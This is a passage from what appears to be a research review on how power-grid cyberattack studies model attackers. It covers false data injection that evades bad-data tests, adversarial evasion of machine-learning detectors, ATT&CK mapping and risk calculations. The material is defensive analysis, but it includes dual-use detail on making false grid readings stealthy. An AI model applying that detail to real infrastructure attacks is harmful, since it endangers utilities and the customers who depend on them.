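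But the chances usually aren't independent. The attackers in Poland damaged equipment at 30 or more sites because the sites shared the same weaknesses. All the readings may also pass through a single point. Xu, Higgins and colleagues suggest that their attacker could either take over the measurements from every RTU or redirect the traffic between the SCADA front end and the control centre. The second route involves far fewer machines, but they are better protected. So the number of falsified meters is a poor measure of difficulty unless the paper specifies where the attacker falsifies the readings.

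Some researchers do include this stage. *Analysing a multi‐stage cyber threat and its impact on the power system* (Al Homoud, 2025) implements five steps: Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Impact. It omits Discovery and Collection, both of which an attacker would need to inject stealthy false data. *Leveraging the MITRE ATT&CK Framework for Threat Identification and Evaluation* (Ekisa, O Briain and Kavanagh, 2024) maps attacks demonstrated on an emulated testbed to both the Enterprise and ICS matrices. Academic researchers can therefore study this stage, but these testbeds show only that an attacker can cross a network the researchers built, with the weaknesses they gave it.

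### Tool development and testing

Academic papers usually cover development better than incident reports do, because researchers publish their algorithms, whereas investigators see an attacker's tools only if they recover them. Attackers can clearly build malware for control systems. Kurt (2025) compares five families of it, including Industroyer and its successor. None of them calculates a consistent set of false readings, but the calculation is simple for anyone who has H.

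The papers take more for granted about testing than about any other stage. A simulation that gives the attacker and the operator the same measurement matrix H cannot show what happens when the attacker's copy is slightly wrong. The comparison set has hardly any evidence on how much real attackers test.

Xu, Higgins and colleagues are unusual in having their attacker test its model of the grid before changing anything. The attacker runs a state estimator on the intercepted readings. If the residual is too high, the model must be wrong, so the attacker waits and collects more data.

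This would have helped the three-bus attacker who overestimated the reactance of line C by 25%. That attacker believes line C carries 0.8 MW for every milliradian instead of 1 MW, and therefore expects meter C to read 0.8 times the difference between meters A and B. The genuine readings are 51, 20 and 28 MW, so the attacker expects about 24.8 MW on meter C and sees 28. The test value works out as

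(0.8 × 51 − 0.8 × 20 − 28)² / (0.8² + 0.8² + 1²) = 10.24 / 2.28 ≈ 4.49

which is above the alarm threshold of 3.84. The attacker learns about the mistake without alerting anyone. In exchange, the attack now requires reading all three meters, not just the two that the attacker alters. A paper that assumes a correct H can avoid the issue only by assuming that this test, or something like it, has already taken place.

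### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Many of these omissions are deliberate. Xu and colleagues (2021) and Xu, Higgins and colleagues (2022) both study moving target defence, in which the operator keeps changing the reactance of some lines so that the attacker's copy of H goes out of date. False readings calculated with the old H are then inconsistent with the genuine ones and can set off the alarm. Both papers assume that the attacker can read and replace every measurement. Xu, Higgins and colleagues concede that their assumptions "may not be practical in real-time operation", but they adopt the strongest attacker because the designer cannot predict who will attack.

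The logic is sound. Let W be the set of attacks that a weaker attacker can carry out and S the set open to the strongest one. If everything in W is also in S, the worst case over the larger set cannot be better than the worst case over the smaller one:

lowest detection rate over S ≤ lowest detection rate over W

A designer who proves that the detection rate is at least 90% for every attack in S has also proved it for W, and doesn't need to know how the attacker got in.

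There are also practical reasons to leave out the intrusion stages. Ways into a network change quickly, from infected emails in one attack to badly configured gateways in another, while the equations of state estimation stay the same. A defence inside the control centre is meant to work after the outer defences fail, as they did in every intrusion in the comparison set, so it makes little sense to test it only against attackers whom the firewall would have stopped. Researchers also cannot test a whole intrusion on a working grid, because an error could damage equipment or cut off customers.

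Defenders also study one stage at a time. In *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems*, McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero (2022) drew requirements for detecting intrusions from the 2016 attack on Ukraine. They then studied how attackers could execute the techniques, partly through purple teaming, in which people playing attackers and defenders work together. A study of one technique can reasonably leave out the rest of the campaign. Likewise, the truth of Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on whether their paper describes earlier steps such as phishing.

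### What the argument requires

The argument works only if the researchers have found the worst case. Testing a defence on a sample of attacks from a very powerful attacker is not enough, because the attacker may have better options outside the sample.

Suppose the operator of the three-bus grid secretly raises the reactance of line C by 50%, the top of the typical range in the 2021 paper. The attacker, who still has the old H, adds 12 MW to each of meters A and C. The alarm now sounds about 83% of the time, compared with 5%, the ordinary false-alarm rate, if the operator had changed nothing. If the attacker adds only 6 MW to each meter, the detection rate falls to about 31%. If the attacker instead shifts the angles at buses 2 and 3 by the same amount, meters A and B change but C does not, so the reactance of line C makes no difference and the detection rate stays at 5%.

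| False readings added to A, B, C (MW) | Detection rate after the change to line C |
|---|---|
| 12, 0, 12 | 83% |
| 6, 0, 6 | 31% |
| 12, 12, 0 | 5% |

A paper that tested only the first attack could report a successful defence against an attacker with full control of the meters. The 2021 paper avoids this mistake. Xu and colleagues prove that the operator can achieve a given detection rate only if the attack is large enough relative to the meter noise, so their guarantee does not cover every smaller attack. They also prove that complete protection requires at least twice as many lines as buses with unknown angles. The three-bus grid has three lines and two such buses, so some attack will always go undetected, however the operator adjusts the lines. They conclude that the worst-case detection rate cannot be improved for grids like this, so their algorithm instead limits the attacker's chances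 of finding an attack that the defence cannot detect.

The other requirement is that the "strongest" attacker is the strongest in every respect that matters. In both papers, the attacker fully controls the measurements but lacks something else. The 2021 attacker can't immediately learn the new reactances, because inferring them from readings takes much longer than one cycle of state estimation and the operator encrypts the commands that change them. That is reasonable for an attacker who only intercepts measurements. But leaving out lateral movement makes this attacker too weak, because an attacker inside the control centre might simply read the new settings. The attackers in Ukraine did more than intercept measurements. They took over operators' screens in 2015 and ran scripts on a SCADA server in 2022.

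The 2022 paper has a similar limit, because Xu, Higgins and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot know the exact pattern their trained autoencoder has learned. The autoencoder looks for unusual sequences of readings. If it raises an alarm, the operator changes the reactances to check whether the attack is real, which costs less than changing them all the time. An attacker who stole the model, or built a good enough substitute, might find false readings that it accepts, and the operator would then have no reason to change the reactances. The worst-case guarantee covers the reactance changes, which happen only after the autoencoder raises an alarm.

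This problem is probably common in research on grid machine-learning models, because a paper can assume that the attacker has access to every meter in the region but not to the model. Whether the attacker could get the model depends on the intrusion stages that the strongest-attacker argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

### Likelihood, rankings and spending

Even a perfect worst-case guarantee cannot show how probable an attack is. The chance that an attempted intrusion leads to harm is the product of at least three others:

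P(harm) = P(entry) × P(reach | entry) × P(success | reach)

Here "reach" means getting control of everything the attack needs, and the vertical bar means "given". Most simulations estimate only the last factor. Estimating only that factor can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented figures shows.

| | False readings | Breaker commands |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an intrusion gets the access the attack needs | 2% | 10% |
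| Chance that the attack then works | 90% | 60% |
| Overall chance | 1.8% | 6% |

Simulating only the second row would make false readings look like the greater threat. Someone deciding how to spend a security budget needs the first row as well. A detector that caught 80% of false readings would reduce the combined risk by about 1.4 percentage points, if the two attacks are separate. Better protection of remote logins that halved the chance of access for both attacks would reduce it by 3.9 points, a difference that no experiment starting inside the operational network could reveal.

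The missing factors are hard to obtain. The comparison set contains only intrusions that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed. Expert judgement is the usual substitute. *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids*, for example, reports discussions with a national cybersecurity agency and several grid operators about the practical relevance of its attacks. This is a sensible check, but Singer and colleagues' 18 experts disagreed so much that a few favourable opinions wouldn't settle the matter. Measurements such as those by Raymaker and colleagues are more promising. They count the devices an attacker might enter, but they don't estimate the chance that anyone will try.

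Some practical conclusions don't depend on these factors. Xu, Higgins and colleagues compare the cost of changing reactances after an alarm with the cost of changing them at regular intervals. Both options face the same attacker, so how the attacker got in doesn't affect the comparison. The result can help an operator choose between these two versions of a moving target defence, but not decide whether to buy one.

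Claims that an attack is realistic, however, do depend on the skipped stages, even if the paper gives no probabilities. The strongest-attacker argument sets practicality aside, so it cannot support Ren and colleagues' description of their setting as practical. Li and colleagues also rank threats when they leave out black-box attacks, so they too need evidence about what access real attackers get.

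## Testing a grid model under the access an attacker could obtain

Researchers can often close a gap marked "assumed" by changing the experiment so that the simulated attacker must obtain the missing capability or attack without it. For attacks on trained models, four changes address most of the rows marked "assumed".

| Assumed row | Usual test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral Movement to every device | The attacker may change every input slightly | The attacker may change only readings from devices within reach of a stated entry point |
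| Avoiding the bad-data alarm | Only the trained model checks the readings | The readings must also pass the residual test |
| Collection of the model, its data or H | The attacker has the current versions | The attacker has only what earlier steps could have yielded, including outdated copies |
| Persistence and Evasion | Nobody looks for the attacker | The defender has a stated chance of noticing |

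The table is this reference's own. Each change has precedents, but none of the studies below makes all four.

### Only the devices within reach

Most evasion tests let the attacker shift every model input by up to a small fixed amount. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) used such a limit in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* and then worked out how much access it implied. Their benchmark compares eight types of detector, six conventional and two that run on a simulated quantum computer. The main dataset comes from a testbed with four relays, and each row holds 128 values, mostly measurements from sensors at the relays.

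For most attacks, Islam and Shihavuddin condensed the 128 values to eight numbers and let the attacker shift each by up to half a standard deviation. In the original data, this moved an average of 108 or 109 of the 128 values by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. An attacker would need to control the sensors at all four relays to do that. Islam and Shihavuddin acknowledge that the limit gives the attacker control of most of the measurements, and they treat it as an upper bound on what a real attacker could do.

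A more realistic test starts from an entry point, traces which devices the attacker could take over from there, and keeps every other reading fixed. In the linear model, this adds one condition. Let U be the rows of H that belong to the meters out of reach. A stealthy attack Hc has to leave those meters alone, so

Uc = 0

On the three-bus grid, an attacker who controls the RTU at bus 2 can reach meters A and C but not B. The row for B is (0, 1), so the second entry of c must be zero. Every stealthy attack then has the form c = (t, 0), which adds t MW to both A and C. An evasion algorithm can therefore vary only t, the size of the attack, instead of two numbers. If the detector flags every t large enough to do harm, the algorithm cannot find a harmful attack that evades it.

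*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) builds a similar limit into its search for disturbances that evade the detector. The added disturbance may shift only the voltage angles that the original stealthy attack already shifted, so evading the detector requires no further meters. But the original attack can shift up to half of the grid's state variables, or 58 angles on the 118-bus system in the DC model, and the limit leaves open how the attacker gained access to all the meters involved.

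*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) limits the attacker more strictly. The attacker can read and alter only compromised sensors and doesn't know H, but learns approximately how the readings move together from past readings at those sensors. A coder would still need evidence that the attacker took over the sensors and evidence of the time spent collecting the readings.

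Which devices an attacker can reach depends on the communication network as well as the map of the grid. In *AdaptoNet* (2026), the attacker blocks a region's readings and trips one line, which can reduce a detector's performance by over 86%. The attacker blocks readings, possibly by flooding communication links, because calculating false ones that obey the grid's physics would take too much computing power. But in the flooding experiment described earlier, the two RTUs under attack kept reporting while 51 others stopped. An attacker trying to block readings near a particular line might therefore block them somewhere else. A better test would start from a chosen entry point and then measure which readings disappear.

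*Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* introduces WATTSON, the simulator used for that flooding experiment. WATTSON runs real network software on an emulated control network and connects it to a simulation of the power flows. To compare it with a small physical grid, the researchers ran the same attack on both, with 20 runs in the simulator. Power levels and network traffic matched well, except that the simulator did not reproduce brief dips of about 4 kW after the attacker's commands.

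In WATTSON's false data injection experiment, the attacker controlled the traffic of four RTUs. The attacker recorded their normal readings for 60 seconds, then shut down two renewable power plants and sent false readings that continued the recorded pattern to the control centre. The plants' output fell to almost nothing, but the control centre still received readings of 691 kW for one and 1.47 MW for the other.

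Readings from the rest of the grid stayed accurate, so they no longer matched the false ones. The state estimator attributed the missing power to more than 2 MW of extra demand at another bus. The researchers point out that this could lead an operator to cut off customers there. A test that let the attacker rewrite every reading would have missed this side effect, because the attacker could have made all the readings consistent.

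### Readings that obey the grid's physics

Simulations of 14-bus and 118-bus grids by Islam and Shihavuddin support the point by Zografopoulos and colleagues that image-style attacks trigger the conventional bad-data test. The test flagged 100% of the readings that an attacker had altered without regard to physics, however small the permitted changes, so the success rate of these attacks against the trained model hardly matters. It flagged random noise of the same size just as reliably. But it flagged stealthy attacks on the AC model, which recalculate all the readings from a shifted state, no more often than untouched readings.

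Physical consistency did not protect the models from an attacker who knew them completely. Islam and Shihavuddin score detectors by averaging their performance on attacks and normal readings, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5. Before any attack, a neural network and the better quantum detector both scored at least 0.988. With shifts of up to a tenth of each state variable's normal variation, the attack lowered the neural network's score to 0.30 on both grids and the quantum detector's to about 0.25. Random shifts of the same size left these two detectors between 0.37 and 0.59.

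Attackers who had to use a substitute model did much worse. At the largest permitted change, attacks designed on a neural network or similar substitute no longer worked against decision-tree detectors when the attacks had to obey the grid's physics. At a smaller change, they kept between a fifth and a third of the effect of attacks that ignored physics. The comparison isn't exact, because the permitted change is measured differently for the two kinds of attack, but it suggests that physical limits and limited knowledge together hinder an attacker much more than physical limits alone.

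Queries may remove part of that protection. Islam and Shihavuddin cite a physically feasible query attack on the 14-bus system that cut one tree-based detector's performance from 0.97 to 0.33. But their own query attacks needed about 600 queries for each set of readings, probably too many to make on a live grid before the readings go out of date.

The benchmark also tests an attacker whose access is close to that of a modest intruder. This attacker alters measurements at one of the four relays and recalculates the values derived from them. A consistency check flagged at most 0.8% of these altered rows, but it flagged every altered row that ignored the physics. With full knowledge of the model, the attacker pushed two detectors below chance, whichever relay the attacker controlled. Both detectors had started only slightly above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how a good detector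 would fare. An attack designed on a neural network or similar substitute model did no more damage to the tree-based detectors than random noise.

### What the attacker could know about the model

A test should limit the attacker's knowledge to what the coded steps provide. If the attacker steals a year of readings from the historian replica in the demilitarized zone, the substitute model should be trained only on the measurements that the replica stored for that year. The test should withhold the detector's alarms unless another row covers their theft, and any copy of H should be as old as the file the attacker found.

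In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek set out to model this kind of limited attacker. They criticize most studies of attacks on intrusion detectors for never explaining how anyone could launch them, which could lead defenders to spend money on hypothetical problems. They list five things an attacker might have: the training data, the list of inputs, the model, feedback from the model, and the ability to change either the traffic or only the numbers calculated from it.

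Mutua and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider with physical and administrative access to the grid company's network. The insider knows which inputs the detector uses but not which algorithm, never queries it, and trains substitute models on recorded traffic. The researchers used the same public dataset as the quantum benchmark and gave the defender and the attacker separate parts of it. They tried the fast gradient sign method at several perturbation sizes, and a saliency method that picks out the inputs that most influence the result.

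| Detector | Accuracy before the attack | Gradient method, size 0.05 | Gradient method, size 0.45 | Saliency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 94.6% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 84.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

Making the attacker an insider is a reasonable way to remove the need for a break-in, but the experiment is less realistic than the scenario. The scenario's detector reads network traffic records, whereas the dataset consists mostly of electrical measurements. Mutua and colleagues criticise earlier studies for letting attackers change any number of inputs, but don't specify which devices their own attacker controls. They also report no bad-data test. The gradient method needs a model with gradients, which decision trees lack, and it is unclear which model supplied them.

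How Mutua and colleagues split the data may also have helped the attacker. Islam and Shihavuddin found that neighbouring rows in this dataset are near-copies. When they split the rows at random, 46% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data, and their best detector scored 0.905. The same detector scored 0.594 when they kept whole recordings apart. Mutua and colleagues describe balancing their subsets by label but don't mention separating them by recording. If they split individual rows, their attacker probably trained on near-copies of the defender's own data, which an intruder recording traffic at another time wouldn't have. Giving the attacker and defender data from different days or recordings would avoid this.

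The type of model matters too. When Islam and Shihavuddin had an attacker alter all four relays consistently, attacks designed on one tree-based detector lowered the scores of other tree-based detectors by 0.07 to 0.24 more than random noise did. The same attacks lowered the scores of four other types by at most 0.06. Learning which type of model an operator uses therefore deserves its own row, even though some operators publish this information. A paper could report results for a substitute of the same type as the operator's model and for one of a different type.

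Stolen knowledge also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues test a defence in which several neural networks vote on each set of readings and the operator regularly replaces the networks. The defence detected up to 94.2% of evasive attacks by an attacker who knew the original network, and more than 99% when the operator also changed the reactance of some lines. Both figures assume that the attacker does not have the new networks, so an experiment should state how old the attacker's copies are and how a newer copy would change the result.

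### The defender's chances to notice

Al Homoud and colleagues trace a false value from a utility's database to a power plant on a simulated nine-bus grid. An intruder moves from the office network into the demilitarized zone and changes a generator's recorded output from 126 to 175 MW. The utility sends the false figure to the balancing authority, which keeps supply and demand equal across a region. The authority's automatic control uses this figure to calculate a new target for the generator, and the utility carries out the command.

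Intrusion detection software flagged eight of about 3,300 network packets, all from the intrusion into the database. To study the worst case, the researchers assume that nobody acts on these alerts. They also assume that the intruder has already entered the office network. The whole sequence takes minutes, so a prompt response might have stopped it before the generator received its command. The researchers wrote the detection rules to catch this particular route, so the eight alerts don't measure how often real software would notice such an attack. But given the alerts, a paper could report both what happens if somebody responds in time and what happens if nobody does.

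The physical effect depended heavily on the grid model. The simulated frequency first swung between almost 0 and more than 100 Hz until the simulation failed, because the model lacked the controls that stabilise real generators. When the researchers improved the model and raised the generator's target from 178 to 200 MW, the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.017 Hz. The change in target was smaller than in the original attack, so the two runs aren't directly comparable, but the first result is still not a sound basis for estimating the damage.

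A defence can also stop an attack outright. In WATTSON, a reproduction of Industroyer disconnected more than 1.6 MW of demand within 12 seconds. The same attack failed when the RTUs accepted connections only from the control server. To succeed, the attacker would also have to impersonate that server, which would add another row to the coding.

An attack on a detector may itself alert the operator. Islam and Shihavuddin set several detectors to raise false alarms on about 1% of normal readings, then ran the same attack against all of them. One detector caught only 1% of attacks, down from 66%, while three others flagged more than 90% of normal readings. Both failures lower a detector's score, but the first gives the operator little warning. An operator who sees constant alarms knows that something is wrong, although a real attack may be hard to find among them.

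Time on the network gives the defender further chances. If the defender has a probability q of finding the intruder on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance of staying hidden for n days is

P(unnoticed) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 3%, an invented value, the attacker has a 97% chance of staying hidden for one day, 50% for 23 days and 6% for 90 days. An attack that needs a long recording therefore carries a risk of being discovered that its success rate against the detector doesn't include.

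### From a success rate to a risk

Every success rate in these studies depends on what the attacker can access, and that access belongs in the same sentence as the number. Ren and colleagues' 74%, for instance, applies to an attacker who has a long record of the detector's past scores, and it excludes cases in which the detector had already missed a damaged line.

The earlier formula for the probability of harm treated everything after access as one success rate. Splitting that rate into three parts gives:

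P(harm) = P(entry) × P(reach | entry) × P(unnoticed | reach) × P(evasion | unnoticed) × P(harm | evasion)

Each condition includes all the earlier ones. "Evasion" means getting the false readings past both the trained model and the residual test. An experiment on a detector normally estimates only P(evasion | unnoticed).

In this invented example, 10% of attempted intrusions get into a grid company's network, and the attack needs devices at four substations. Once inside, an intruder has a 25% chance of taking over any one substation. If the four chances are independent, the chance of taking over all four is 0.25⁴, or about 0.39%.

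Now suppose that the company uses one password at all four sites and that an intruder has a 20% chance of obtaining it. Without the password, the chance at each site is only 6.25%. The overall chance for any single site is the same as before:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25

But the chance of taking over all four is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625⁴ ≈ 0.20

which is about 51 times the independent figure. In both cases, the intruder takes over one site of the four on average, so someone who looked only at averages would see no difference. With independent sites the losses are scattered, and with a shared password they usually come all at once. Default and reused passwords made this a practical concern at the Polish wind and solar farms.

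| Step (all figures invented) | Independent sites | Shared password |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker enters the network | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker reaches all four substations | 0.39% | 20% |
| Nobody notices in time | 50% | 50% |
| False readings pass the model and the residual test | 80% | 80% |
| The operator takes a harmful action | 25% | 25% |
| Harm per attempted intrusion | 0.004% | 0.2% |

A paper that tested only the detector would report 80% in both cases, but ten attempts a year would cause harm about once in 50 years with a shared password and about once in 2,560 years with independent sites. To calculate the risk, the analyst also needs to know how severe the harm would be.

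The table keeps the other steps the same, but a shared password would probably affect them as well. Someone who logs in with a valid password looks like an employee, so they may be more likely to stay unnoticed. But changing the password would lock the intruder out of all four sites at once. Because the steps are linked, an analyst should base all the figures on the same kind of attacker. If the chance of reaching the substations comes from incidents involving skilled state hackers, the chance of detection should too.

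The time an attack needs can also change which attack ranks higher. The 50% in the table assumes 23 days on the network with a 3% daily chance of discovery. Suppose another attack fools the detector 95% of the time but needs 90 days of recordings. It would rank higher by success rate against the detector, but with the shared password its overall chance of causing harm would be about 0.03%, less than a sixth of the first attack's.

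Even the multi-stage study by Al Homoud and colleagues gives no probabilities for these steps, and errors in estimating them multiply. The 0.2% would fall to 0.0125% if the true probabilities of the four steps other than evasion were all half the invented ones, and rise to 3.2% if they were all double. Researchers who test a model should therefore publish the conditional rate and the access it requires, so that a grid company can add its own estimates for the other steps.

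### A reporting template

Four entries are enough for readers to see what a result depends on. The examples are codings of the insider attack and the attack on a single relay, both original to this reference.

| Entry | Mutua and colleagues, insider attack | Islam and Shihavuddin, one-relay attack with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Access claimed | An administrator who can record traffic, knows the detector's inputs and can alter them | Control of one relay's measurements and complete knowledge of the detector |
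| Evidence for it | Insider: argued, from official categories of insider threat. Recording traffic and altering inputs: assumed. Training substitutes: simulated | Control of the relay and theft of the model: assumed. Consistent changes to the measurements: simulated |
| Stages omitted | Taking control of the sensors, avoiding the bad-data alarm, staying unnoticed while recording | Every step before the attack itself, and staying unnoticed |
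| Conclusions that depend on them | That the attack is realistic. The measured loss of accuracy on this dataset does not | Any claim about how likely the attack is, which the paper does not make |

This is quick to fill in for a paper that deliberately assumes the strongest attacker. The paper only has to list every intrusion stage as omitted and state whether its guarantee depends on the attacker lacking anything.

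## Where the mapping itself misleads

Looking up an attack step in ATT&CK shows whether MITRE lists a real example of it. A step without an example may be infeasible, but it may also have happened unnoticed or be too new for anyone to have tried. The entry looks the same in all three cases, so a missing example is weak evidence that an academic attack is infeasible.

### Attacks that nobody reports

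ATT&CK is subject to survivorship bias because attacks that nobody noticed or reported never reach it, and these differ systematically from the attacks that do. Operators can hardly overlook an outage, but a stealthy false data injection attack is designed to go unnoticed.

Even an operator who follows MITRE's detection advice could miss false readings. MITRE's October 2026 text for Reporting Message gives four detection rules, all of which look for readings from an unexpected source, such as an unrecognised program or a device with the wrong network address. One rule also compares the reading with an independent measurement, but it still requires a hardware address mismatch. An attacker who controls a genuine RTU could therefore send false readings that get past all four. The entry's predecessor, *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020), gave broader advice, including a check against expected values.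 If operators don't find such attacks, MITRE has no examples of them to add.

Other evidence can help separate the three explanations. Testing an attack on equipment shows whether it is feasible. To look for past attacks that nobody noticed, an operator could compare archived SCADA readings with records collected through a separate channel, such as billing meter data. If neither gives an answer, attackers may not have tried, perhaps because stolen passwords already let them open breakers directly.

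The record of a well-documented attack can also change. MITRE took almost four months to create its entry for the attacks in Poland. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers an attack on a second heat and power plant. The attackers apparently reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private APN (a closed mobile network for an organisation's own devices), and then took disruptive action there.

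The coding of the Polish attacks above follows CERT Polska's first report, so it omits this intrusion. The first heat plant suggested that lateral movement is a serious obstacle, but the second is a reason to be less confident of that.

Commentators sometimes supply missing details of an attack before investigators do. A guest column in Water Online (2026) says the British power plant was shut down using "similar techniques" to those used against American water utilities. No public account of the British intrusion supports this. If a coder accepted it, each attack would look like evidence of how the other was carried out.

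### How much one campaign can change

The current release has ten ICS campaigns, so each one accounts for ten percentage points of any total. There are even fewer grid cases, so each one shifts the percentages more. All three Ukrainian attacks in the comparison set involved unauthorized commands. Adding the Polish case reduces the share from 100% to 75%, and adding the British plant as well makes it either 60% or 80%, depending on whether the attackers issued unauthorized commands there.

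The absence of false readings from so few cases says little about how common they are. None of the four grid campaigns in the comparison set appears under Reporting Message. Suppose these four were a random sample of all grid attacks, and investigators always recognised false readings. Even if 53% of grid attacks included them, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of four:

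(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about half. If all four attacks had included false readings and investigators recognised them only half the time, there would still be a 6% chance (0.5⁴) that nobody reported any. The four are also not a random sample, because they are attacks that somebody noticed.

The count also depends on what MITRE treats as one campaign. The 2026 wave of attacks on American water utilities affected at least 12 states and 100 municipalities, according to *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. MITRE records that the attackers used manufacturers' programming software to send unauthorized commands to controllers at multiple victims. It treats the wave as a single campaign, which makes it one of ten cases. If each victim were counted separately,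 the wave could outnumber everything else in the catalogue and make unauthorized commands look almost universal.

Counting campaigns is better for measuring how many attackers have chosen a method, while counting victims is better for estimating which method a utility is most likely to face. The number of victims can overstate how many attackers chose a method, because one group's decision to attack 100 similar targets is not 100 independent decisions.

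### What happens to the grid afterwards

ATT&CK records what attackers do to a control system, but hardly anything about what happens to the power grid next. *Advanced Persistent Threat Kill Chain for Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (Presekal, Stefanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a kill chain that continues to the end of a blackout. The chain has six stages (A to F) and 23 smaller steps. Stages A to D run from preparation to the first harmful command and mostly reuse steps from existing frameworks. The nine new steps are in stages E and F.

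Stage E divides the physical consequences into seven steps. First, the attack changes the grid, for example by disconnecting a line. This causes problems such as overloads or low voltage. Operators and automatic systems try to correct them, if necessary by cutting off some customers. If that fails, equipment starts to disconnect in a slow cascade. At the point of no return, events move too fast to control. A fast cascade follows, then a blackout. Stage F covers the effects on society and the restoration of the control systems and the grid.

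Presekal and colleagues could not test the middle of this sequence with the two Ukrainian attacks they use for validation. Public reports on the 2015 and 2016 attacks contain no information about cascading failure or a point of no return, because investigators described the computers and control systems, not the electrical measurements. For the 2022 attack, the available facts fit mainly into stages C and D.

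Presekal and colleagues simulated an attack on a standard 39-bus grid with 27 substations. The attacker disconnects three lines at one substation and floods its network with traffic, so that the control centre's commands don't arrive in time. Voltages begin to oscillate, protective relays disconnect more lines, and two generators shut down. The resulting partial blackout leaves 12 buses without power and cuts off 2,285 MW of demand.

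An ATT&CK coding would list almost the same techniques for the simulated attack and the 2016 attack in Ukraine, although the simulated attack caused more than 11 times the loss. The 2016 attack also sent unauthorized commands at a single substation and included an attempted denial of service, but it cut off only about 200 MW. Much of the difference comes from the grid and the response. Ukrainian operators quickly switched to manual control, while nobody in the simulation could intervene in time. The simulation shows that an attack on a single substation can collapse this test grid, but not that a real grid in normal operation would collapse in the same way.

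A false data injection attack doesn't fit neatly into stage E. Presekal and colleagues describe a sequence in which the attacker disturbs the grid and the operator tries to repair it. With false readings, nothing may be physically wrong until the operator reacts, so the attempted repair causes the first harm. A coder who uses stage E should record whether the operator's response limits the damage or causes it.

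Presekal and colleagues also treat the number of steps as a measure of quality. They add nine steps to the existing 14, an increase of 64%, and conclude that this makes their kill chain more effective at identifying the stages of an attack. But more steps help only if analysts have evidence for them, and Presekal and colleagues acknowledge that the power-system data is usually missing and that the kill chain has no quantitative measures.

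### What four practitioners thought was missing

Mc Cabe and Houmb (2026), in *Enhancing the MITRE ATT&CK Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, looked for gaps in the ICS matrix by examining what real attackers did. They chose four Russian groups, Dragonfly, Sandworm, TEMP.Veles and ALLANITE, but dropped ALLANITE because the literature barely mentioned it. They analysed 14 articles and reports on the other three.

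Mc Cabe and Houmb had expected to find attacks that exploited sensors and other field equipment directly, but found none. The attackers typically broke into office computers, moved into the operational network, took over an operator's display or an engineering workstation, and sent commands from there. Mc Cabe and Houmb then looked for other aspects of these attacks that the matrix omits, and made six proposals.

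The proposals were evaluated through interviews with security professionals who work with control systems. Of the eight contacted, five agreed to an interview and four were interviewed. Three worked for Norwegian energy companies and one for a security services provider.

| Proposal | What it would cover | Interviewees in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impact | Harm to services that people depend on | 4 |
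| Inhibit recovery | Deliberate delays to repairs and restoration | 4 |
| Cascading effect | Failures that spread through connected systems | 3 |
| Exploiting process control | Disruption of processes that must stay stable for safety | 3 |
| State manipulation | Changes to a physical state, such as a breaker's position or a pressure | 1 |
| Review of techniques such as Brute Force I/O | The boundary between control systems and physical equipment | 0 |

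No interviewee opposed any of the six. Those who weren't in favour were neutral or had no opinion. Mc Cabe and Houmb inferred the levels of agreement from the conversations, so the table summarises their interpretation rather than votes.

Mc Cabe and Houmb describe their study as exploratory and acknowledge its limits. Four people are too few to validate the proposals, and all four worked in the Norwegian sector. More than 100 experts took part in the initial review of ATT&CK for ICS. For reports outside academic journals, Mc Cabe and Houmb searched two security companies and one government agency, chosen because they already knew them. Some of the companies' reports were behind paywalls, and commercial interests may have influenced the content.

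Mc Cabe and Houmb selected the groups because ATT&CK already documented their techniques against control systems, so their study is unlikely to find attackers missing from ATT&CK. They also took inspiration from the kill chain by Presekal and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement on cascading failures and social impact is not independent confirmation.

The evidence for cascading effects is particularly thin. Mc Cabe and Houmb cite the blackouts in Texas in 2021 and Spain in 2025, but no one has attributed either to a cyberattack. In Texas, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for about four minutes, and nine minutes below that level could have caused a total blackout. This shows how close a grid can come to collapse, but not whether an attacker could cause it.

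The interviewees' complaints about the existing ATT&CK framework may be more useful than their views on the proposals. They called it reactive, and two wanted more detail on how attackers carry out each technique. One worked with equipment at Purdue Level 2, where the ICS matrix should be most relevant, but used only the Enterprise matrix because most of the machines ran Windows. If practitioners choose a matrix by operating system, two people could describe the same intrusion with hardly any entries in common.

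The six proposals would add detail about the consequences of an attack, while much of the academic work concerns how to make the measurements consistent. None of the proposals would separate false readings that pass the residual test from those that fail it.

### One false reading, four counts

The choice of ATT&CK version and level of detail can also make an attack step seem to have a precedent. In one step, the three-bus attacker replaces the readings of meters A and C. The table counts the real examples a coder would find for this step before and after the April 2026 restructuring. The counts include campaigns, groups and malware, and the grid examples are those directly connected with attacks on Ukraine's grid.

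| How the coder records the step | Identifier | Examples | Grid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026: Spoof Reporting Message | T0856 | 1 | 0 |
| After, with the sub-technique: Reporting Message | T1692.002 | 1 | 0 |
| After, without the sub-technique: Unauthorized Message | T1692 | 8 | 4 |
| By its effect: Manipulation of View (2025 text) | T0832 | 2 | 1 |

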